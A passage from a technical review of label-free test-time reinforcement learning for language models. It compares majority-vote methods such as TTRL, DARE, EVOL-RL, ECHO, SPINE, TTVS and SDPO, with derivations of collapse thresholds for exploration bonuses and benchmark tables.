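| 52 and 60 (wrong) | 1 each | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 0.150 | −1.68 | −0.77 |

DARE's bonus raises the correct answer's advantage from exactly zero to a positive value. But the largest advantage goes to 13, a wrong answer that the model gave once and wrote fluently.

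The bonus changes the advantages only when the answers differ in confidence. If they all have the same entropy $u$, the reward simplifies to $c+(1-c)\,n(y)/M$, where $c=\alpha(1-u)$. GRPO's normalisation cancels both the constant $c$ and the factor $1-c$, so rarity alone has no effect. DARE therefore works only if the model writes correct minority answers more confidently than wrong ones, and Du and colleagues report that they often observed this. On hard problems, average entropy can also exceed 1, which turns the bonus into a penalty.

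DARE also prunes answers with a very small share to reduce noise. In the example, this could remove 52 and 60. The remaining responses would then be compared only with each other, and the advantage of 25 would become negative again.

On AIME 2024 and AMC, the pass@1 results for two small models separate the effects of the parts:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
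|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Shared reward only | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| With the bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| With pruning | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| With both (DARE) | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

Adding the bonus to the shared reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points. Adding it after pruning helped more, raising accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but that is still less than the 3.3 points one AIME question is worth. With the larger Qwen3-4B, DARE scored slightly below TTRL on AIME 2024 (47.8% against 48.7%). The bonus is meant to keep rare correct answers available, but Du and colleagues don't report pass@k, so it is unclear whether DARE does this.

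### Unusual reasoning on both sides of the vote

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority vote and also rewards novel reasoning. A separate embedding model converts each response's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that similar arguments have similar lists. Novelty is 1 minus the average of two similarities, one to the other responses on the same side of the vote and one to the nearest neighbour in the whole group. EVOL-RL then rescales novelty to between 0 and 1 separately for each side. Responses with the winning answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and the others earn between −1 and −0.5, so a losing response always earns less than a winning one, however novel it is.

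If novelty is evenly spread on each side of the group of eight, the three responses that answer 40 have advantages of +1.58, +1.25 and +0.92. The five losing responses have advantages from −0.42 to −1.08, whereas under the plain vote each has −0.77. If a response that answers 25 has the most unusual reasoning on the losing side, its penalty shrinks by almost half, but its advantage stays negative.

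That changes when the vote is very scattered. If novelty averages 0.5 among both winning and losing responses, and fewer than about one response in six gives the winning answer, the group's mean reward drops below −0.5 and the most novel losing responses get a positive advantage. Models can start near this point on hard questions, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on AIME 2024.

Unlike the plain vote, EVOL-RL produces an update when all the responses agree, because the responses still differ in novelty. But this update lowers the probability of the most typical responses even when their answer is correct, and the rescaling spreads small differences in wording across the full range of rewards.

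The method assumes only that unusual reasoning is worth keeping, not that rare answers are correct. Its assumption is weakest among losing responses, where the most unusual argument may be incoherent.

Zhou and colleagues add an entropy bonus and raise the upper clipping limit to 0.28. The table gives their results with Qwen3-4B-Base, as pass@1 / pass@16:

| Training questions | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
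|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
| AIME 2024 | TTRL | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | Novelty reward only | 16.6 / 26.9 | 9.2 / 32.2 | 75.3 / 89.0 |
| AIME 2024 | EVOL-RL without novelty | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 | 79.4 / 93.0 |
| AIME 2024 | EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 79.6 / 93.6 |
| MATH-500 | TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 |
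| MATH-500 | Novelty reward only | 12.8 / 38.8 | 12.5 / 37.4 | 76.3 / 92.6 |
| MATH-500 | EVOL-RL without novelty | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 | 79.3 / 88.7 |
| MATH-500 | EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 79.8 / 93.8 |

TTRL's 16.7 / 16.7 on AIME 2024 shows extreme narrowing. After training on the 30 questions, the model solved five of them on every attempt and never solved the other 25. The untrained model could solve about ten within 16 attempts.

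On its own, the novelty reward raised pass@16 over TTRL by 4.5 to 13.7 points in all six comparisons. How much it adds to the entropy bonus and clipping depends on the training set. When the model was trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 16 points. When it was trained on AIME 2024, which is closer in size to a typical test-time problem set, the drop was only five points, and the entropy bonus and clipping mattered more.

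Zhou and colleagues also checked whether correct answers survive when the majority is wrong, by measuring the share of such questions in the MATH-500 run that had at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Over the full 180 steps, it fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL and stayed about the same with EVOL-RL, starting at 50.1% and ending at 50.9%.

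Part of EVOL-RL's gain in accuracy may come from longer reasoning. Between steps 40 and 105, its average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while TTRL's responses became slightly shorter. There is also some evidence that EVOL-RL's methods became more varied. In the AIME 2024 run, another language model compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and judged that 22.2% of the pairs used different approaches after training, up from 11.1% before. The comparison covers only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

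Adding the novelty and entropy bonuses and the looser clipping to ordinary GRPO with true labels raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025, so these changes also help when labels are available.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

Another approach is to try to produce more variety during sampling, instead of rewarding it after the model has written its responses. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with 12 complete responses. In each, it finds the two tokens at which the model was most uncertain and generates two new continuations from each of those points. This gives 12 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 60 responses. The continuations reuse the text before the branching point, so if the branching points are evenly spread, this method needs only 60% of the tokens that 60 separate responses would.

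The method assumes that an uncertain token marks a choice between lines of reasoning. Such tokens are often connecting words like "but" and "however", which can introduce a new idea or just a new phrasing. A branch also inherits any mistake made before it, so the votes of five responses from one tree are not independent. Du and colleagues found that TTRL's accuracy dropped sharply as the overlap between responses increased, though they varied the overlap through sampling settings and did not test trees.

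With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, branching raised pass@1 from 15.8% to 21.0% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 76.9% on MATH-500. With Llama-3.1-8B, branching raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 16.9% on AIME but lowered it from 63.7% to 59.5% on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues compare the trees with ordinary sampling but not with trees that branch at random tokens, so the results don't isolate the effect of using entropy to choose where to branch. They also don't report pass@k for k greater than 1.

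The other half of ETTRL reshapes the advantages and gives more weight to confident responses, although the paper emphasises exploration. It multiplies each advantage by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which is higher when the response has lower entropy than the group's average. This keeps the model from learning too much from a winning response it was unsure of. But if the answer 25 loses the vote, the advantage of a response that gave it confidently can fall from −0.77 to −0.93, whereas DARE would give the same response a bonus.

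The entropy factor contributes little beyond limiting extreme updates. Clipping all advantages to the range from −2 to +2 gave average scores of 49.1, 41.1 and 37.1 for the three models tested, compared with 49.3, 42.3 and 37.1 for the entropy factor and 45.9, 40.3 and 35.3 for TTRL.

### When branching wastes its budget

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that branching at high entropy can reduce exploration. Uncertain tokens tend to come in runs, so a few responses with long uncertain passages used up most of the branches, and most of the others got between one and three. The search then covers few separate paths. Liu and colleagues describe ETTRL as giving every tree the same number of branches, so Zhao and colleagues may have measured a different version. Even when every tree gets the same number, neighbouring branching points in one response are likely to produce nearly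 the same continuations.

Their remedy, Entropy-Confidence Hybrid Optimization (ECHO), sets the number of branches at each point to between one and four. High entropy increases the number, and high confidence across the group reduces it. ECHO also cuts off a branch when its confidence stays low or keeps falling, or when its entropy rises sharply several times in a row. During the update, it gives more weight to uncertain tokens and allows smaller changes to confident responses.

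The pruning rests on the assumption that a hesitant attempt is probably a bad one, which is the opposite of treating uncertainty as a sign of something worth exploring. A correct solution may need a long passage in which the model is unsure. On AIME 2024, raising the pruning threshold from 0.4 to 1.2 cut pass@16 from 30.0% to 16.7%, and pass@1 from 10% to zero. (By the paper's definition, confidence is an average of probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the code presumably calculates it differently.)

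Zhao and colleagues report mainly pass@16. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B after training on MATH-500:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 |
| TTRL | 23.6 | 30.0 | 87.2 |
| ETTRL's branching | 26.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| EVOL-RL | 26.7 | 33.3 | 86.0 |
| Self-certainty reward | 30.3 | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| ECHO without its tree | 23.3 | 33.5 | 77.4 |
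| ECHO without the extra weight on uncertain tokens | 30.0 | 42.5 | 89.4 |
| ECHO | 33.3 | 43.3 | 90.0 |

The tree accounts for most of ECHO's gain, and weighting uncertain tokens accounts for 0.6 to 3.3 points. But the result without the tree is hard to interpret, because that version scored ten points below TTRL on MATH-500, although removing the tree should bring it closer to TTRL's ordinary sampling. The second-best method overall was a reward for self-certainty, which has no exploration term.

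ECHO beats EVOL-RL in this table, but EVOL-RL beats ECHO in a later version of Zhou and colleagues' paper. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 with both methods. ECHO reached a pass@16 of 30.6% on AIME 2024 and 31.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.2% and 41.9% for EVOL-RL. ECHO's score on AIME 2024 was below the untrained model's 32.4%. Different response limits may explain some of the disagreement, since Zhao and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens and Zhou and colleagues allowed 12,288, and EVOL-RL's improvement came with much longer responses.

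### Updating only the decision tokens

Wu, George and colleagues (2025), in *SPINE*, sample responses in the usual way but train on only a small part of each one. They sort its tokens by entropy and set a threshold that best separates a low group from a high one. They then update the policy only on the high-entropy tokens, which they call forking tokens. A reward that may be wrong therefore doesn't directly train the model on the other tokens, such as those in the routine steps of a calculation.

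A second term keeps the entropy of the forking tokens within a band. The upper limit is their median entropy, and the lower limit is the median minus a robust measure of spread. Suppose five forking tokens have entropies of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0. The band runs from about 0.9 to 1.2, so training raises the entropy of one token and lowers that of two. Around half of the forking tokens lie above the median, so much of the term's effect is to lower entropy. SPINE also recalculates the band from the current policy, so if all the entropies decline together, the band declines too and doesn't hold them at their original level.

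Wu and colleagues measured pass@1 with one deterministic answer per question and a single random seed. The steps from TTRL to SPINE, with Qwen3-1.7B, were:

| | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Updating the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 26.7 | 59.0 |
| Updating the tokens above the adaptive threshold | 30.0 | 60.2 |
| Adding the entropy band (SPINE) | 36.7 | 62.7 |

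On AIME, the adaptive threshold adds one solved question out of 30 over TTRL, and the band adds another two. SPINE also prevented the shrinking responses and late fall in accuracy that Wu and colleagues saw with TTRL. The experiments don't include pass@k, so we can't tell whether SPINE also prevents narrowing.

SPINE doesn't favour rare answers. The majority answer still determines the reward, so when 40 wins the vote, training lowers the probability of the decisions that led to 25. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling entropy can stabilise training on a consistently wrong majority but can't correct it.

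### Asking the same question in different words

A wrong answer may win the vote because of how a question is phrased. *TTVS* (Test-Time Variational Synthesis; Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rewrite each question in several ways and trains it on all the versions. One of its two kinds of update takes a separate vote for each version, using that version's own group of responses. The other takes a single vote over a mixture of responses to all the versions.

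For example, four responses to the original question might give 40, 40, 25 and 13, and four responses to a rewritten version might give 25, 25, 25 and 40. A vote among the original responses alone would reward 40, but a pooled vote would reward 25, by four votes to three. Pooling helps when mistakes depend on the wording and the correct answer doesn't. It fails when the model makes the same mistake under every wording, or when the correct answer appears under only one.

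To rewrite a question, the model receives the question and its majority answer, with instructions to write a version that has the same answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the model may change the problem to fit it. The only check on a new version is a length limit of 1,024 tokens.

Bai and colleagues report pass@1 only. For Qwen3-4B, the results with each kind of update were:

| | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA |
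|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 85.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Pooled vote only | 86.4 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| Separate votes only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 46.6 |
| Both | 90.3 | 71.1 | 48.0 |

They describe the pooled vote as the exploration part, yet it alone improved on TTRL by only about one point. Most of the gain came from the separate votes, which can't directly correct the original question's label. This suggests that training on more varied questions helps more than combining their answers. Separate votes also require a full set of responses for every version of the question, so additional training may account for some of the difference.

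Comparing scores from different papers can't show which method is best. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, Bai and colleagues report 26.7% for TTRL and 36.7% for their own method, while Du and colleagues report 48.7% for TTRL. The two TTRL scores differ by 22 points, more than twice the 10-point improvement that Bai and colleagues report.

The gain from rewriting also depends on a filter. The method rewrites a question only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the responses agree with the majority answer. With these limits, Qwen3-4B reached 90.3% on MATH-500. It reached only 86.4% with a lower limit of zero and 86.2% with a lower limit of 25%, little better than TTRL's 85.0%. Training uses no labels, but finding the best limits required comparing scores on the test questions, which someone adapting a model to unlabelled problems couldn't do.

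## How large a bonus must be and where it enters the update

Without labels, nobody can tune an exploration bonus by checking which strength yields the most correct answers, so it would help to calculate the strength in advance. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, by Jaeho Hwang and Uiwon Hwang, derives thresholds for that strength. It analyzes the average update to the logits of the possible answers, one problem at a time. Collapse here means that one answer takes nearly all the probability.

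### Three regimes

In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration is a pull of strength $c$ towards giving every answer the same probability. Suppose there are $n$ possible answers, the leading one has probability $M$, and the others share the rest equally. The leader then loses probability if

$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

and gains if $c$ is smaller. With ten answers, the right-hand side is 0.10 when all of them are equally likely, rises to 0.278 when the leader has half the probability, and falls towards zero after that. This gives three regimes, which the following strengths illustrate:

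| Strength of the pull | Leader that starts at 15% | Leader that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ends at 95% | ends at 95% |
| 0.20 | ends at 10% | ends at 76% |
| 0.30 | ends at 10% | ends at 10% |

When the bonus is below 0.10, only policies with a dominant answer are stable, and when it is above 0.278, only an even spread across answers is stable. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration than undoing it, and a bonus is most effective when applied from the first step.

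The boundaries also depend on the reward. For the majority vote with ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.363 and 0.766. A pull towards an even spread is a poor remedy for collapse because, above the upper boundary, the model gives all ten answers equally often and loses any information it had about the problem. A bonus for rare answers can stop collapse while keeping one answer more likely than the others.

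### The threshold for a rare-answer bonus

Hwang and Hwang add $c\log(G/N)$ to the majority-vote reward of each response, where $N$ is the number of responses in the group of $G$ that give the same answer. Close to collapse, most groups are unanimous and teach nothing. Nearly all the others contain $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one different answer. Each copy of the leading answer scores $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, and the odd one out scores $c\log G$. The odd answer therefore gains only if

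$$c\,\log(G-1) > 1$$

For groups of eight, $\log 7$ is 1.946, so $c$ must exceed 0.514. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this threshold very sharp:

| $c$ | Score, leading answer | Score, odd answer | Advantage, leading answer | Advantage, odd answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.25 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

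A bonus of 0.5 reduces the gap between the scores to 0.03, but the division scales that gap back to full size, so a bonus that is slightly too weak has no effect in these groups.

A bonus just above the threshold does not remove the leader. If $c$ is 0.6 and the other responses all give different answers, the leader still gains probability when it has two to five of the eight responses, and loses it only when it has six or more. These gains and losses balance when the leader has about 71% of the probability.

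### Adding the bonus after the division

In a group with seven matching answers and one different one, the majority-vote rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so dividing by it makes the differences between them three times as large. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up in this way. The vote gives the different answer an advantage of −2.65, and the bonus adds $\frac{7}{8}c\log 7 = 1.70c$ after subtracting the group's average bonus. The coefficient $c$ must therefore exceed 1.554 to make that answer's advantage positive, which is about three times the earlier threshold.

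A policy that hasn't collapsed yet produces more mixed groups, in which the standard deviation is larger and the division enlarges the rewards less. It needs a smaller bonus, as these thresholds for problems with free-form answers show:

| | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| After the division, to prevent collapse | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
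| After the division, to undo collapse | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

To prevent collapse, a bonus added after the division must be 2.3 to 2.7 times as large as one added before it, or about three times as large if the problem has only ten possible answers. To undo a collapse, it must be up to eight times as large. When the bonus is added before the division, the same minimum size is enough to prevent a collapse or undo one.

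The difference matters when someone copies a coefficient from one method to another. DARE adds its bonus before the division, while an entropy bonus or KL penalty in GRPO's loss enters separately and isn't divided. TTRL's usual KL penalty has a strength of 0.001, which by Hwang and Hwang's rough comparison is more than 300 times too weak to prevent collapse. Some variants of GRPO avoid the issue. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and leaves out the division, so the threshold near collapse for groups of eight is 0.514 wherever the bonus enters.

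Subtracting the mean can itself weaken a bonus. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse bonuses for pairs of responses that differ. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. In larger groups, the average update keeps some of the bonus's proper weight, but always less than half: a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. A larger coefficient can make up this loss if the bonus is a separate term, but generally not if it multiplies a quality score. On survey questions where the model's answers should match the spread of human opinion, GRPO with two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and a corrected update lowered it to 0.08. The rare-answer threshold of 0.514 already allows for this effect, since subtracting the same mean from two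 scores doesn't change which is higher.

When a checker fails every response in a group, all the outcome rewards are zero, so a bonus added before the division supplies the only differences. The division then cancels the bonus's coefficient, just as it enlarges tiny differences in confidence, so lowering the coefficient doesn't weaken the bonus. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this cancellation and attributes to it the collapse of language-model agents trained with a dense prediction reward.

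*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) gives an example in which failed responses have adjusted rewards between −0.30 and −0.05, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of up to about ±1.4. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the GRPO runs that broke down ended with responses of one or two tokens. In all three runs without the division, responses stayed at around 300 tokens, but each setting was run only once.

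The rare-answer bonus avoids this danger under a majority vote, because rewards are equal only when all the responses agree, and then their bonuses are equal too. For the same reason, the bonus can't restart learning in a unanimous group.

### Why temperature doesn't prevent collapse

Sampling at a temperature $T$ divides the logits $z$ by $T$. If the update uses probabilities at the same temperature, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $1/T$ times the gradient with respect to $z/T$. Converting the resulting change in $z$ back into a change in $z/T$ means dividing by $T$ again, so

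$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{z}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{T^2}\times\big(\text{the rate at temperature 1}\big)$$

At a temperature of 2, the policy follows the same equation at a quarter of the speed and still ends on one answer, because a higher temperature adds nothing to the update that would keep the policy spread out. With the Adam optimiser, which largely ignores gradient size, the policy moves at half the speed.

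Training at a high temperature can even make the model look more collapsed at the normal temperature of 1. If two answers have odds of 10 to 1 at temperature 2, their odds are 100 to 1 at temperature 1. In one set of simulations by Hwang and Hwang, a policy trained at temperature 1 took 950 steps to put 99.9% of its probability on one answer, while a policy trained at temperature 2 took 100 steps, with both measured at temperature 1. Across 64 simulated settings, 62 runs collapsed onto the same answer. The argument leaves out sampling noise and treats an answer as a single choice.

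### A test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang first tested the thresholds on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options, which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered with a single letter. They used groups of 8 to 64 responses and tried both placements of the bonus. Every run that started from a spread-out policy collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

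They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with LoRA adapters on 128 problems from MATH-500, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. They used the labels to select the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on about half of them. After 200 steps, they sampled 32 solutions to each problem. A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95% of the solutions with an answer gave the same one. (The count left out problems on which the leading answer already had at least 90% before training, and those on which too many solutions had no final answer.) A process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, also chose the best of 32 new solutions. The averages, in percent, were:

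| | Collapsed problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by the process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| No bonus | 72.5 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0.6 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 71.7 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 52.8 |

The same coefficient prevented collapse in all six runs when the bonus was added before the division, but in none of the five runs when it was added after. In runs with other coefficients, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after, consistent with the predicted 0.514 and 1.375.

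The bonus kept a correct answer available on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it, but single answers were much less accurate. Whether this is a good exchange depends on having something that can pick out the correct solution. The process reward model did better with the bonus than without it in five of six runs. But it did best of all with the untrained model, so for someone with such a selector, training was a waste of effort on these problems. (The 3.4-point gap between the untrained model and the bonus runs is small enough to be chance.)

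The way the problems were selected makes this an unfavourable test for TTRL. Without the bonus, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53.7% to 50.4%, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bonus would help or hurt where majority-vote training works well.

The results don't show that bonuses work better before the division. In three runs with a bonus of 1.45 after the division, pass@32 was 70.8% and pass@1 was 40.4%, slightly better overall than with a bonus of 0.6 before the division. However, about 13% of the problems had collapsed, and the share was still rising. Larger bonuses quickly became harmful. With a bonus of 0.8 before the division, one of three runs stopped producing final answers, and pass@1 averaged 24.3% in the other two.

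### Why a symmetric bonus can't correct the majority

The rare-answer bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer overtake a wrong majority. The bonus depends only on how often each answer occurs, so if two answers ever had the same probability, their average updates would be identical and they would stay equal from then on. The equation for these average updates also has a unique solution when run backwards, so the two answers must have been equal from the start. Answers that start with different probabilities can therefore never become equal, so the less likely one stays less likely.

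The bonus doesn't even favour the correct answer over other losing answers. In the earlier group of eight, where the wrong answer 40 beats the correct answer 25 by three votes to two, a bonus of 0.6 before the division gives advantages of +1.08 for 40, −1.50 for 25 and −0.08 for each of the three single-vote mistakes. The bonus almost doubles the penalty on the correct answer, from −0.77 under the plain vote, because the single-vote mistakes are rarer.

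The same limit applies to an entropy bonus over answers and, as far as Hwang and Hwang can tell from its description, to TTRL-Guard. Changing the order requires information about the content of an answer, such as the result of running code to check it, though DARE's use of confidence can also do so.

These results describe the average update, and sampling noise can reverse the order when two answers start close together. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens in majority-vote training without a bonus. A few lucky groups can put the runner-up ahead early, and the reward then widens its lead. In a simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The noise grows with the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the noise relative to the initial lead.

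Shared weights can also change which answer wins, because an update to one answer or question changes the logits of others. When Hwang and colleagues trained models on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, the answer that initially led won on 68% of the questions, compared with a predicted 83% for questions trained separately. This noise depends on how close the answers are, not on which is correct, so it can overturn a right majority as well as a wrong one. In large batches, however, shared weights may favour correct answers, as Wilson and colleagues found.

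### When problems collapse together

The thresholds apply to one problem at a time, and Hwang and Hwang calculate most of them for policies with one leading answer and all the others equally likely. They don't account for a model settling on the same answer across problems, which happened in the multiple-choice experiment. In nine of ten runs that collapsed from a spread-out start under the agreement reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter for all 64 questions.

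Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how this can happen with a simplified model of $N$ yes/no problems. The logit of problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is shared, like a general preference for saying yes. The strength of the sharing is $\lambda$. Each $u_i$ learns only from its own problem, which provides $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ learns from all of them.

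With majority votes among three samples, a problem whose preferred answer has probability $p$ pushes its logit towards that answer at an average rate of

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This push is zero at 50%, peaks at about 79%, and then weakens. Suppose the model leans towards yes on half the problems and towards no on the other half, all equally strongly, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then moves $v$ slightly towards yes, the model becomes more certain on the problems where it leans towards yes and less certain on the others. As long as $p$ is below 79%, this strengthens the push towards yes and weakens the push towards no, so $v$ moves further towards yes. Above 79% the effect reverses and the shift fades.

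Collapse therefore depends on whether the problems become confident before the shared preference takes over. Adding problems slows the first process, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but not the second. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $F_0$ is the initial push, $F_{\max}$ is its largest value and 2.6 comes from simulations. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the preferred answers start at 62%, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Below this number, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Well above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the majority-vote reward rose to almost 1.

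This would explain why He and colleagues found training stable on small sets of problems and unstable on large ones. It also suggests that adapting to a single problem avoids this kind of collapse, though the model can still narrow on that problem. The critical number varies. In the multiple-choice runs, the questions collapsed together even though there were only 64 of them, perhaps because a preference for one letter carries over unusually easily from one question to another.

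Ding also trained small Transformers to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed so that no weight could push all the answers the same way never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias. The theory's predictions of which networks would collapse, made from the initial network, were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

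The theory suggests a different bonus, which rewards a balance of answers across problems instead of variety within each one. In the simplified model, a bonus strength above 0.5 prevented the shared collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformers, the bonus kept the answers balanced between yes and no, but accuracy still fell to chance. Once the bonus limited the general preference for one answer, another shared direction became dominant, and the network divided the inputs by a rule unrelated to their sums.

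## Feedback, critics and step-level rewards as dense signals

Neither a pass/fail checker nor a bonus for rare answers distinguishes a program with one misplaced index from one that solves the wrong problem. But running a program usually shows more than whether it passed, such as the line that crashed and the input that caused the crash. In mathematics, a separate model can look for the first wrong step. Signals like these can train a model before its first success, though most of them depend on information from outside the model.

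### Rereading a failed attempt with its error message

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turns written feedback into a separate training signal for each token. One round has five steps:

1. The model writes several attempts from the plain prompt.
2. The checker runs each attempt and returns feedback, for example a division-by-zero error with its line number.
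3. SDPO builds a second prompt from the problem and the feedback. If another attempt in the group passed, the prompt can include that solution too.
4. The model processes its original attempt again under the second prompt, which gives new probabilities for the tokens. It writes no new text, so this step is cheap.
5. The optimiser moves the model's probabilities under the plain prompt towards the new ones.

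For a problem $x$, feedback $f$ and the attempt so far $y_{<t}$, the advantage of a candidate token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It is positive when the feedback makes the token more likely. In one example from the paper, the model has to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and gets the feedback "Don't include n." With some plausible probabilities, the advantages are:

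| Candidate token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, at the start of the line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| `+`, after `range(1, n` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)`, in the same place | 0.08 | 0.75 | +2.24 |

SDPO computes advantages for the model's most likely tokens at each position (the top 20 in the test-time runs), so training makes the closing bracket more likely even though the model didn't write it there. If every program in a group fails, GRPO would leave all these probabilities unchanged.

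SDPO's signal is dense but not intrinsic, and it depends on the model's ability to use the feedback. In ordinary training on 131 programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, versus 41.2% for GRPO. With the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

One ablation separates the effect of the feedback's content from that of the signal's density. SDPO still beat GRPO with its advantages averaged into a single number per attempt, but the token-by-token version did better. So part of the gain comes from having more information about the failure, and would remain with a sparse signal.

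SDPO can also narrow a policy. When the second prompt included the model's original attempt along with the feedback, the model stuck more closely to what it had already written. After training, its next-token entropy was 0.23, compared with 0.38 when the prompt left out the attempt, and its accuracy was 44.5% instead of 48.3%.

### Reaching the first success on a hard question

The test-time experiment in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* trains Qwen3-8B on one pass/fail programming question at a time and measures discovery time, the number of attempts up to and including the first correct one. It uses 19 questions on which the model had less than a 50% chance of producing a correct answer within 64 attempts. For nine of these, the "very hard" ones, the chance was less than 3%. The experiment includes only questions that at least one of the compared methods solved.

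SDPO updated the model after every 16 attempts. One baseline drew independent samples from the unchanged model. The other kept the weights fixed too, but put the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, dropping the oldest when it ran out of room. Each method had a budget of 2,750 attempts per question:

| | All 19 solved | All 19, mean attempts | Very hard solved | Very hard, mean attempts |
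|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 78% | 894 | 53.2% | 1,739 |
| Independent samples | 72.3% | 1,145 | 41.5% | 2,180 |
| Feedback in the prompt | 68.4% | 1,141 | 35.6% | 2,121 |

The paper's headline claim, that SDPO needs a third as many attempts, applies only at the point where each method has a 22% chance of having solved a very hard question. Measured by the mean number of attempts, SDPO was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as independent sampling, and it was slower on eight of the 19 questions. These means count an unsolved question as 2,750 attempts.

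The baseline for the very hard questions is also uncertain. It comes from 2,944 independent samples per question, and the reported averages imply that four of the nine questions had exactly one success each and the other five had none. One success on any of those five would have added about ten points to the 41.5%, nearly closing the gap with SDPO.

The stronger evidence comes from a question that neither baseline solved within the budget. SDPO first solved it after 321 attempts, or 20 updates. When the model tried again with one round of feedback in its prompt, it never succeeded on 15 of the 19 questions, so the feedback didn't simply give away the answers. Small corrections seem to have added up over many updates, and plain GRPO couldn't have made any of them before the first success.

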